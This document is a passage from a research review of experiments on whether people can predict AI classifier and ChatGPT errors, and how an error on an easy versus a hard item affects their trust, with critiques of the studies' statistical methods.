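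In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked both questions. Their 149 participants looked at pictures of baseball and other sports, said whether each was about baseball, and then predicted whether a classifier would say so. They learned the classifier's answer after each picture. Participants who saw only the pictures labelled about 98% of them correctly, so the true label is a very good substitute for what people thought in this experiment.

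Their forecasts were much worse. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block, so always forecasting the true label would have scored 14. These participants averaged 12 in the first block. To score 12, a person who knows every true label has to predict two errors that don't happen, plus one more for every real error they foresee. So many of them were trying to guess where the classifier would fail, and doing it badly, rather than always forecasting their own labels.

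Yang and colleagues' participants may not have done the same. Giving a label and a forecast one after the other may encourage people to make them differ, and the feedback made it obvious that this classifier was often wrong. Glasgow and colleagues also didn't compare familiar categories with unfamiliar ones. But their experiment shows that people can know what a picture shows and still not expect the classifier to agree.

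*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides better support for some degree of projection. It compared people's own choices in a series of decision problems with their predictions of what a generative AI would choose. Another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans. The link between people's own choices and their predictions was broadly similar for AI and for humans. Depending on the problem, it was between 0.63 and 1.24 times as strong for AI, and usually a little weaker. Unlike photographs, the decision problems had no "true label" for people to predict, so the result is a clearer sign of projection than a forecast of "barn". However, it concerns a different kind of system and does not show whether projection is stronger for familiar things.

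### What seven raters can measure

Besides describing pairs of categories rather than individual participants, the familiarity score has other weaknesses, including noise. If half of all people would call a pair familiar, a panel of seven could easily give it a score of 0.29 or 0.71. Random noise of this kind usually makes an association look weaker than it is, so it doesn't threaten the finding, and the true association may be stronger than the measured one.

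A more serious weakness is that the raters saw the trial's images while rating. There were 300 trials for 167 pairs, fewer than two per pair on average, so a score may partly reflect how clear a particular photograph was. A blurred photograph of a barn might lower the score for barns and flagpoles even if every rater knew what a barn was.

The score also mixes how well people know two categories with how different the categories look. Barns and flagpoles would be easy to tell apart even for someone who had rarely seen either. The classifier probably makes different kinds of mistakes on easy and hard pairs. It might confuse two breeds of terrier because they look alike, and a barn with a flagpole because of an odd detail in the photograph.

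### Errors on two trials out of three

The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the trials, far more often than any classifier people would choose to use. If it had been right on 90% of trials, participants with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had an overall fidelity of about 80%. Their actual overall fidelity of 49.83% therefore doesn't show that people predict classifiers no better than chance.

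Sensitivity, specificity and the two familiarity coefficients are safer, because Yang and colleagues calculated them separately for hits and errors. The mix of hits and errors could still have affected them indirectly. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't count the errors, but the 100 photographs that a classifier had mislabelled probably included a lot of strange ones. Seeing so many might have made people more suspicious of the robot than usual. If so, they would foresee even fewer errors in ordinary use than they did here. The effect on the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pairs is less clear.

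### Many forecasts of few photographs

The familiarity coefficients have very large *z* values, 29.28 on hits and −42.82 on errors. A *z* value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 or below about −2 as statistically significant. These *z* values depend on a questionable assumption about the data, so the results may be less certain than they appear.

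Yang and colleagues' regressions had a random intercept for each participant, which allowed some people to be better forecasters than others, but no such term for the photographs. Some photographs are misleading for reasons unrelated to familiarity, and hundreds of people saw the same ones. If a strange photograph of a barn leads 300 people to the same wrong forecast, the regression treats this as 300 independent pieces of evidence about familiar categories, when it is closer to one.

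Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *How Many Participants?*, a paper on reaction-time studies, notes that ignoring differences between items has long been considered statistically inappropriate. The standard remedy is a model with crossed random effects, which treats both the people and the items as samples from larger populations so that the conclusions can extend to new people and items. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes this approach for reasoning research. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that in brain imaging the stimuli matter as much as the human subjects. It points out that many researchers are happy to compare five very different stimuli with five others, although most would be wary of doing this with people.

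In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 94,582 forecasts came from at most 300 different trials, or about 315 forecasts per trial. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When a predictor is the same for every observation in a cluster, the variance of its coefficient grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Here each trial is a cluster. The correlation is unknown, so the table tries two guesses.

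| Correlation between forecasts of the same trial | Standard error grows by a factor of | *z* on hits | *z* on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the regressions' assumption) | 1 | 29.3 | −42.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 | −7.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.8 | 3.0 | −4.4 |

The familiarity interaction holds under either guess, but the margin of error is wide and the evidence is not overwhelming. With a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio on hits would run from about 1.5 to 6. If many trials in the two sets shared a photograph, there would be fewer clusters and the evidence would be even weaker.

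The regressions also assumed that familiarity affects every participant equally. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* tested this sort of assumption in simulations where the average effect was zero but the effect varied between clusters. Models that ignored this variation found a significant effect in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, instead of the intended 5%, even when they included a separate intercept for each cluster.

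Some of these faults can matter little when the effect is large. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* examines designs in which each condition has to use different items, much like the familiar and unfamiliar pairs here. In its worked example, getting the structure of the item effects wrong made no important difference because the effect being studied was so large. But the model did include item effects and was wrong only about how much they varied, which is a milder fault than leaving them out.

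The gap between hits and errors is better supported than the familiarity result. Yang, Folke and Shafto averaged the forecasts for each image before running their regression, so 41 people agreeing about one strange photograph counted as a single data point. The gap was still 53 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. No published reanalysis or new experiment appears to have done the same for familiarity. A reanalysis would take little work, since Yang and colleagues promised to put their raw data and analysis code on GitHub. Refitting the two regressions with a random effect for each photograph would show how much of the reported certainty is justified, although it could not recover what participants thought the photographs showed.

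## Forecasting experiments with a familiar and an unfamiliar subject

Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object also look different in photographs, so it is hard to isolate the effect of familiarity. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, avoided this problem by presenting the same cases under two sets of names. Some participants worked with SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether they have eaten. Most people have some idea of what alcohol does on an empty stomach. Others worked with ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same values and logic, but units of alcohol became pH, weight became an "occupational exposure limit", and an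 empty or full stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50, which few people would understand.

The correct answers for SafeLimit came from the Widmark formula, a standard way to estimate blood alcohol, and 0.08% or more counted as over the limit. Celar and Byrne picked cases between 0.06% and 0.09%, half over the limit and half under, so the right answer was seldom obvious.

### Two phases and four experiments

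In the first phase, participants saw 16 cases, each with the app's answer and a one-sentence explanation, for example that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. They rated how helpful each explanation was. In the second phase, they saw 16 new cases without the app's answer. In two of the experiments, they forecast the app's answer. In the other two, they imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. They also rated their confidence in each response and received no feedback.

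The app was either right about every case or wrong about every case. To make it wrong, Celar and Byrne reversed its answers and its explanations so that, for example, drinking less would put someone over the limit. The table shows how often people's responses in the second phase agreed with the app's answers. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Experiment | Second phase | App | Participants | Agreement with app: alcohol | Agreement with app: chemicals |
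|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast the app's answer | Always right | 177 | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | Make own decision | Always right | 173 | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | Forecast the app's answer | Always wrong | 184 | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | Make own decision | Always wrong | 186 | 43% | 53% |

In the forecasting experiments, agreement and fidelity are the same. People who knew the subject were 10 percentage points better at forecasting the app's correct answers (F = 28.68, p < .001) and 10 points worse at forecasting its wrong ones (F = 34.95, p < .001). Yang and colleagues found the same familiarity interaction with photographs. The differences for people's own decisions were also statistically significant (F = 10.41 and 55.62).

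The result adds to the photograph experiment because the familiar cases were no easier for the app than the unfamiliar ones. It also depends less on a few odd items, since both groups saw the same 16 cases under different names. Celar and Byrne report that in the first two experiments, the difference between the subjects was in the same direction for most of the cases.

### Forecasts and people's own decisions

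The experiments on people's own decisions roughly show what participants thought the right answer was, which the photograph experiment did not record. The next table compares every response with the original formula, whichever app the participants had seen. For the wrong app, this means subtracting its agreement figures from 100%.

| App in the first phase | Subject | Forecasts that match the formula | Own decisions that match the formula |
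|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Alcohol | 66% | 63% |
| Always right | Chemicals | 56% | 57% |
| Always wrong | Alcohol | 58% | 57% |
| Always wrong | Chemicals | 48% | 47% |

The two figures in every row differ by no more than three points. People forecasting the app's answers did about as well as people answering for themselves, as they would if they fully projected their own beliefs onto the app. The interaction could therefore come entirely from people's own accuracy, as in the two-label model, and there is no sign in the figures that people expected the app to be more reliable about alcohol than about chemicals.

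The forecasts and the decisions came from different people, though, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about individual cases. Deciding whether to drive also involves caution, which could affect the results. In Experiment 2, people's decisions matched the app's more often when it answered "over the limit" or "unsafe", as expected if some people were being cautious. Celar and Byrne excluded 49 people from that experiment and 59 from Experiment 3b for strongly opposing ever drinking and driving or ever handling such chemicals, but people with milder caution would remain.

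### How much people learned from the app

The same table allows a rough estimate of how much the first phase changed people's forecasts, though Celar and Byrne do not make this calculation and it compares separate samples of people. In the alcohol groups, forecasts matched the formula 66% of the time after a correct app and 58% after a wrong one. In the chemical groups, the figures were 56% and 48%. The difference was 8 points for both subjects.

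The midpoint between the two figures is 62% for alcohol and 52% for chemicals. If the right and wrong apps influenced people equally in opposite directions, knowledge of alcohol raised accuracy about 12 points above guessing, and the first phase shifted it by about 4 points either way. The assumption of equal influence is untested because everyone saw an app's answers before making forecasts.

On this estimate, people who knew the subject learned as much from the app as people who didn't. They made worse forecasts of the wrong app because they started with more correct beliefs, which 16 wrong answers were not enough to overcome. The estimate is imprecise. The reported F values imply a standard error of nearly 2 points for each 8-point difference, so the true effect of the first phase could easily be about 5 points larger or smaller in one subject than in the other. For people's own decisions,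 the differences were 6 points for alcohol and 10 for chemicals. This might mean that people who know a subject are harder to mislead, but the 4-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### Rejecting the explanations but not the answers

People found the app's explanations more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the app was right, but much less helpful for alcohol when it was wrong (F = 92.54 in Experiment 3a and 119.94 in Experiment 3b). Celar and Byrne conclude that people who knew the subject could readily identify the app's errors. Yet the same people then mostly forecast that the app would answer correctly. Someone who realised that the app always got alcohol backwards could have scored about 60% by forecasting the opposite of their own answer, but the average was 42%.

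Celar and Byrne suggest that people may have believed the app was meant to reach the right answer and could do so, and therefore relied on their own understanding of the subject instead of the answers they had seen it give. If so, noticing a classifier's errors does not necessarily help people forecast its next error.

But people may not have noticed that the answers were wrong. An explanation that says Elliot was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach makes no sense, even if he was under the limit. His blood alcohol was so close to 0.08% that a participant could easily think the app had given the right answer for a silly reason. Celar and Byrne reversed the answers and explanations together, so the helpfulness ratings can't show whether people objected to the answers or the explanations. They recommend an experiment that pairs wrong answers with sensible explanations, which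 would help to settle this. Asking participants after each case whether they thought the app was right would also help.

People were more confident about alcohol than about chemicals in all four experiments, including the two in which the alcohol groups agreed with the app less often. Celar and Byrne think these ratings reflect people's confidence in their own knowledge of the subject, not in their understanding of the app. Someone who is sure that a driver is over the limit, and assumes the app will agree, will be confident in the forecast without thinking the app is especially good at judging alcohol.

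### One pair of subjects and an app that is always wrong

Celar and Byrne compared only one familiar subject with one unfamiliar subject, and the two differ in other ways. People have moral views about drink-driving, for instance, that they don't have about pH. They may also have had misleading beliefs about the chemicals. Drinking the same amount over a longer time leaves less alcohol in the blood, so if ChemSafe used exactly the same logic, a longer exposure made a chemical safer, the opposite of what most people would guess. (An example in the paper's introduction has a longer exposure making a chemical unsafe, so it isn't clear how the app treated this feature.)

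People who know about alcohol in a general way evidently find SafeLimit's formula hard to predict, even with feedback. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had already used SafeLimit with 127 people, who forecast 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without. Across both phases, those who saw only a plain statement of each outcome were right 59% of the time, and those who saw explanations were right 61% to 64% of the time. Forecasts improved from the first phase to the second when the question concerned gender or stomach fullness, but not when it concerned weight, units or time. A barn is a much better example of an easy category, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether people are more likely to expect a classifier to be correct on easy categories.

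Celar and Byrne acknowledge that an app that is wrong about every case would never reach the market. They used one because the cases were so close to the limit, and they wanted to give people the best chance of detecting the errors. A real classifier is usually right, so people would see mostly correct answers before an error, as in Experiment 1. If the app in that experiment had then made an error on similar cases, people would have forecast the error about 34% of the time for alcohol and 44% for chemicals. These figures are 100% minus the shares that forecast the correct answer. They hold only if the app's errors would not be on unusually hard cases.

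### Forecasts with feedback

Since at least 2017, researchers have used visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about a picture, to test whether people can learn a system's mistakes. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) first asked 88 people who had never used such a system to predict whether it would answer each of 1,000 questions correctly. The participants expected it to be right 75% of the time, but it was right only 62%. They were often optimistic about questions with a number as the answer, such as how many people are in a picture, although systems of that time were bad at counting. This could be because people find counting easy or because they think computers are good with numbers, but the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

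In a second experiment, each participant worked with a single question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures. Some received feedback on the first 50. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, report the results for the other 50:

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Simple strategy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
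| Forecast whether the system will be right | 63% | 76% | 58% (always say "right") |
| Forecast the system's exact answer | 21% | 51% | 31% (give its most common answer to the question) |

Feedback helped a lot, and much of what people learned was how the system tended to answer. For example, they learned that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it estimated the number of people from the general layout of the scene. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2017 version of the paper, which gives the same results, had only two participants per question in each condition.

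People may have learned so much more here than from Celar and Byrne's wrong app because the mistakes were easier to see. Anyone can recognize rain in a picture, but few people can tell whether a driver's blood alcohol is 0.085% or 0.075%. The participants also had to forecast each answer before seeing it, so they knew at once when they had misjudged the system.

Feedback helped less in the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues. After a poor first block, participants who saw only the pictures averaged 13.4 correct forecasts out of 20 in the second block and 12.8 in the third, still below the score for always forecasting the true label. Unlike the question-answering system, this classifier had no bias towards one answer for participants to discover, since it mislabelled baseball as other sports as often as the reverse.

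A larger and more recent experiment suggests that people rely on familiar ideas even after feedback. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practising with feedback, participants forecast which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single idea that comes readily to mind, such as the number of likes, and applied it much as a person would. They were right only 54% of the time for the other algorithms, some of which used very simple but unexpected rules, such as counting commas.

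This supports half of the familiarity interaction, since people forecast an algorithm well when it used a familiar idea as they would have. It doesn't properly test the other half. Some of the algorithms used a familiar idea badly, for example by adding random noise to the like counts before ranking posts by them. Forecasts of these were poor, but not clearly worse than forecasts of noisy algorithms that used unfamiliar ideas. Nobody can foresee random noise, though, and Popowski and colleagues did not separate out the pairs of posts that the noise had put in the wrong order.

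### Guessing which wrong label a classifier chose

To forecast a classifier's error in ordinary use, a person has to suspect that it will be wrong and predict which wrong label it will give. People seem to be much better at predicting the label. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers a picture, gave them its true label, and told them a classifier had mislabeled it. The workers then picked the classifier's label from five options. Without any explanation of the classifier's reasoning, they were right 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another, compared with 20% for random guessing.

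They did best when the classifier had confused two things that look alike (87% and 84%). They did worse when it had relied on the surroundings (75% and 59%), as when it labelled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. The other four options came at random from about 1,000 labels, so most would have had nothing to do with the picture, which made the task easier than it sounds. Still, people who know what a picture shows can often see what a classifier might mistake it for, once they know it has made a mistake.

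*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found something similar with pictures designed to fool a classifier. In one experiment, 200 people saw meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". They picked the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. In another, people saw images of handwritten digits, altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, and had to choose which digit other than the true one the network had given as its label. For 73% of the images, people chose the network's label more often than chance.

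Zhou and Firestone also compared forecasting with labelling. They gave one group 48 labels and asked which the machine had chosen for each pattern, and asked another group what the pattern was. 88% of the forecasting group and 90% of the labelling group matched the machine more often than chance. As in Celar and Byrne's experiments, people did about as well when giving their own answer as when forecasting the machine's.

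*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people have in common with the network in these experiments. Its reanalysis found that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the small number of options. In new experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Educated guesses can still help people predict a classifier's wrong label when there are few options.

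Knowing that an error has occurred makes a large difference. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) used the same format as the barn trial but did not tell people which pictures the classifier had got wrong. The errors were on both ordinary photographs and "natural adversarial images", unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but classifiers confidently get wrong. Their regression implies that a typical participant who saw no explanation forecast about 97% of the classifier's correct answers, 27% of its errors on ordinary photographs and 26% of its errors on the adversarial ones. When the classifier was wrong, these participants usually chose the true label, even though the classifier's label was also on the screen.

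## What people say they expect on easy and hard items, before and after an error

People's predictions of a classifier's label are weak evidence of how likely they think it is to be right. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) showed participants school mathematics problems and asked directly for the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. ChatGPT isn't a classifier in the sense used so far, but the problems were multiple-choice, so like a classifier it had to pick one answer from a short list. Dreyfuss and Raux measured how hard each problem was for people, not how familiar it was.

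### Stated chances on mathematics problems

The 414 problems came from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. Most were for fourth or eighth graders, and 13% were for high-school students. Dreyfuss and Raux had adults solve the problems online and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%. On average, about 42 people attempted each problem. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly. It failed on roughly a fifth of them whether they were easy or hard for people.

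In December 2023, 911 people each saw ten of the problems. They solved each one and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got it right. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen human test-taker. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. People earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Estimates for ChatGPT | Estimates for a random person |
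|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of a correct answer | 80% | 64% |
| On the easiest problems | about 90% | about 85% |
| On the hardest problems | about 65% | about 30% |
| Change per extra percentage point of difficulty | −0.32 | −0.65 |
| Share of estimates that were exactly 100% | 43% | 14% |

If 10% of people fail one problem and 70% fail another, these slopes imply that participants would rate ChatGPT's chances about 19 points lower on the harder problem, and another person's chances about 39 points lower.

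These results directly support the expectation claim, at least for mathematics and for ChatGPT as people saw it in 2023. Participants gave the system a higher probability of being right on problems that people find easy. Because they stated a probability, their own accuracy can't have produced the pattern the way it can when people forecast labels. The slope was the same when Dreyfuss and Raux compared each person's estimates only with that person's other estimates, so it doesn't come from pessimistic people happening to see harder problems.

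The difficulty score describes the problem, not the participant, like the familiarity score in the barn experiment. A retired engineer may find a high-school problem trivial but still lower the estimate for ChatGPT because most people would fail it. Participants had just attempted each problem, so their own struggles probably influenced their estimates, but the slope doesn't separate that influence from their beliefs about how hard the problem is for other people.

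### Whether the expectation comes from projection

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the slope by what they call human projection. In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for an AI system is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

The weight λ runs from 0, where the person knows exactly what is hard for the system, to 1, where the person assumes that the same things are hard for it as for humans. This is a weaker assumption than belief projection, because the person doesn't have to expect the system to give the same answer they would.

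The experiment gives better evidence of what people believe than of why they believe it. Someone could expect ChatGPT to do worse on hard problems without projecting human difficulty onto it. A six-step problem gives any solver more chances to slip than a one-step problem, and a person might reason the same way about a pocket calculator. Dreyfuss and Raux compare their participants with an ideal observer who knows that ChatGPT learned mostly from internet text and so sees no reason for its accuracy to depend on human difficulty. But this observer might still guess that the internet contains more worked examples of fractions than of calculus, and so expect ChatGPT to do better on fractions.

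How wrong they were is also a little less certain than it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux report a slope of −0.001 for ChatGPT's actual accuracy, with a standard error of 0.001, which seems far smaller than −0.32. The two figures appear to use different units, though. Accuracy counts as 0 or 1 and the stated chances run from 0 to 100. In the units of the stated chances, ChatGPT's slope would be about −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.1. Participants' expectations were still too steep, but ChatGPT may have done slightly worse on hard problems. (More recent models often do worse on items that people find hard, as *SciPredict* (2026) found for predicting the results of experiments and *The Shared Word* (2026) for Dutch word puzzles.)

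The slope for ChatGPT is only half the slope for a person. People may project only partially, with λ somewhere below 1, or they may project fully but think ChatGPT is so much better at mathematics that it can solve even hard problems. To compare these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux took the most optimistic tenth of the participants who had judged other people, because their high estimates made them more like the participants judging ChatGPT. This group's slope was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. This fits the second explanation, but the comparison involves only about 22 people. It also selects people with shallow slopes, because the scale stops at 100 and nobody can have a very high average without giving high estimates to hard problems too.

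### Trivia questions, where expectations of AI barely moved

The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues suggests the opposite. Participants' estimates for another person followed their own self-rated scores, but their estimates for an AI system barely did. The experiment was run in January 2023 with 203 people and used language models older than ChatGPT.

To test whether people think an AI system struggles where they do, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In their version, the number of questions someone gets right in a set depends on ability minus difficulty, plus noise. They applied the same equation to people's score estimates. A participant's estimate of their own score depends on how able they think they are and how hard they found the set. Their estimate of another's score depends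 on how able they think the other is and how hard they think the set was for the other.

The three models differ in what a participant carries over from the first estimate to the second. Kelly and colleagues fitted each model to the early rounds and measured how well it predicted the next round's estimates. The figures are average log-likelihoods, where closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Model | Assumed ability of the other | Assumed difficulty for the other | Fit: another person | Fit: AI system |
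|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | Same as own | Same as own | −2.69 | −3.36 |
| Differentiated by ability | Own, plus or minus a gap on each topic | Same as own | −2.00 | −2.18 |
| Fully differentiated | Separate | Separate | −2.13 | −2.13 |
| Random guessing | – | – | −2.56 | −2.56 |

Random guessing gives each of the 13 scores, from 0 to 12, a probability of about 8%. By the same conversion, the undifferentiated model typically gave the estimate people made for the AI system a probability of 3.5%, and the fully differentiated model gave it about 12%.

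The undifferentiated model is the simplest form of projection. It predictably fails for the AI system because most participants thought the system was better than they were, which the model can't represent. It also fits judgments about other people poorly. The second model is a fairer test of the expectation claim because it allows participants to think the AI system is far more able than they are, but still assumes they expect it to struggle on the same sets they do. In this respect it resembles the full projection of Dreyfuss and Raux. It was clearly the best model of judgments about other people but not about the AI system, which suggests that participants did not use their own sense of a set's difficulty to judge how the AI system would do on it.

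But the margin for the AI system is small, at 0.05 compared with 0.13 in the opposite direction for other people. All of these figures come from participants who received feedback. After each set, they saw their own score next to the other's, so they could learn whether the AI system did badly when they did. Some may have assumed this at first and then changed their minds. The participants without feedback are better evidence of what people expect at the outset, but only about 34 of them judged an AI system.

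### Reconciling the two results

Dreyfuss and Raux asked people about single problems, some of which almost everyone solved and some of which almost everyone failed, while Kelly and colleagues asked about sets of 12 questions. A set may contain three very hard questions and three very easy ones, so much of the variation in difficulty disappears in the total. This can't be the whole explanation, since participants' estimates for other people did move with their own scores on the same sets. But if the slope for AI is half the slope for people, as it was in mathematics, it would be easy to miss with sets of questions and a few dozen participants.

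Self-rated scores also mix difficulty with personal ignorance. Someone who has never played a video game will do badly on questions about video games, but will know that this is due to their own inexperience and have little reason to expect a computer to share it. The difficulty measure in the mathematics experiment largely removes the effect of such personal gaps by averaging over many people. If this is the right explanation, people expect AI to struggle with what is hard for everyone but not with what is hard only for them. That would matter for the prediction about familiarity, because not knowing terriers is a personal gap of this kind.

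Mathematics may also differ from recall. A hard trivia question is usually about an obscure fact, which a computer can look up as quickly as a famous one, but a hard mathematics problem takes more work than an easy one. Participants in the trivia experiment might reasonably have thought that the AI system had stored the answers to easy and hard questions alike. However, one of the experiment's four topics was mathematics, and participants perceived nearly the same gap in ability between themselves and the more accurate AI systems there (1.69 on the model's scale) as on questions about cities (1.72). These figures measure perceived ability overall, not how it varied with difficulty, so they don't settle the point. Kelly and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether participants' estimates for the AI system followed their own scores more closely on the mathematics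 sets.

A ceiling could also flatten the trivia result. A participant who thinks they scored 5 can rate the AI system 6 points higher, but one who thinks they scored 11 can add only 1. Estimates for the AI system will then vary less than self-ratings, even if people believe that the same sets are hard for it. Yet participants with the highest self-ratings rated the AI system slightly below themselves on average, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain their estimates. If anything, the ceiling was more of a problem in the mathematics experiment, where 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, but the slope was still clear there.

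How the researchers introduced the AI may have mattered too. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants animations of ChatGPT answering everyday requests, a year after its release. The trivia participants judged an "AI system" when far fewer people had talked to one. People may expect a system that chats like a person to have a person's weaknesses.

The mathematics result deserves more weight than the trivia result as evidence about easy and hard items. The mathematics experiment had many more participants and a much wider range of difficulty, and its questions were about one item at a time. Still, the trivia result is a good reason not to assume the same slope in every field. Neither experiment used photographs, where an easy item is one that people recognise at a glance.

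### Surveys of people who use AI every day

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent, small survey of students and staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. The survey ran in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. By the third wave, all participants used ChatGPT and nearly all used AI daily. One question asked how many of the AI's results were correct for simple, difficult and complex problems.

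| Type of problem | Answer | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | All results are correct | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| Simple | All or most are correct | 83% | 88% | 78% |
| Difficult | All results are correct | 16% | 22% | 36% |
| Difficult | All or most are correct | 42% | 72% | 73% |
| Complex | All results are correct | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| Complex | All or most are correct | 32% | 48% | 45% |

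In every wave, people were more confident in AI on simple problems than on complex ones. This agrees with the mathematics experiment and suggests that the belief persists with daily use, but the evidence is weak. The 5% in the third wave is a single person. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, recruited anyone willing to take part, and let participants decide what counted as simple. The question was also about results people already had, so some answers may accurately describe experience rather than expectations.

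The same participants answered differently about particular problems. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), which covers only the third wave, reports that among those who consulted ChatGPT, 94% thought its solution was correct for a question about a right-angled triangle, 88% for a probability question, and 94% for a much harder problem about maximising a factory's profit. People who say that AI is less reliable on complex problems may therefore still believe the solution it gives them to a particular one.

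These figures need even more caution than the others, because Huemmer and colleagues give the share of participants who solved the profit problem as 47.8% in one place and 13.0% in another, and their tables differ slightly on how many consulted ChatGPT. At most, the results are a reason to separate what people expect before an answer from how they judge it afterwards.

### Why an error on an easy item should cost more trust

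Errors on easy items are more surprising because people expect fewer of them. Participants in the mathematics experiment gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they expected errors more than three times as often on the hardest problems.

In the model that Dreyfuss and Raux use, people treat each result as evidence of a single underlying ability, so a failure on one problem lowers their trust in the system on others. Surprise alone doesn't explain that drop. Able systems rarely fail easy problems, so a failure there is strong evidence that the system isn't able. A failure on a hard problem is weaker evidence, because all systems sometimes fail those.

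Suppose a person thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak system gets 80% and 40%. These numbers are invented. The person sees one result and updates by Bayes' rule.

| What the person sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected accuracy on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
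| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 62% |
| Success on a hard problem | 67% | 67% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 25% | 50% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 5% | 42% |

If a strong system fails an easy problem 1% of the time and a weak system fails it 20% of the time, the odds after a failure are 20 to 1 that the system is weak. After a failure on a hard problem, the odds are only 3 to 1. This reasoning is sound if the system fails more often on the problems that people find hard. If it fails easy and hard problems equally often, as ChatGPT 3.5 nearly did, a failure on an easy problem is no stronger evidence of weakness than any other failure, and the person loses too much trust in the system.

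In the second part of Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, participants first estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and estimated its chance on the first problem again. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their estimates more when the failed problem was easy, and a success raised them more when the solved problem was hard.

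Problem difficulty had a modest effect on expectations after a failure. The regression coefficient implies that failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing a hard one, with a standard error of about 2. For a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points. The effect of difficulty was larger after successes, at about 13 points for ChatGPT and 16 for a person. Each type of result came from a pool of only ten problems, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the estimates. Participants also saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and a ridiculous explanation of a simple sum might put people off more than the wrong result does.

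Other researchers have found an effect in the same direction. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Papenmeier and colleagues showed that people think a predictive model is less accurate when it errs on tasks described as "easy" than when it errs on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Such a comparison can change the description alone, so it complements the mathematics problems, where easy and hard items differ in many other ways.

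### Losing trust while working with an aid

In the first of two target-detection experiments published in 2006, an automated aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less afterwards and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where its help would have been useful. They also lowered their criterion for reporting a target and performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

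The second experiment compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on both easy and difficult trials, and varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, and errors on easy trials again did more damage. The first experiment is the cleaner comparison, because the aid in the second that erred on both easy and difficult trials may simply have erred more often.

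In both the target-detection experiments and the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy item reduced people's confidence on hard items. Neither result shows how much confidence people lose on other easy items. The single-ability model predicts that they lose some there too, but perhaps only a little, since even the weak system in the example above gets most easy problems right.

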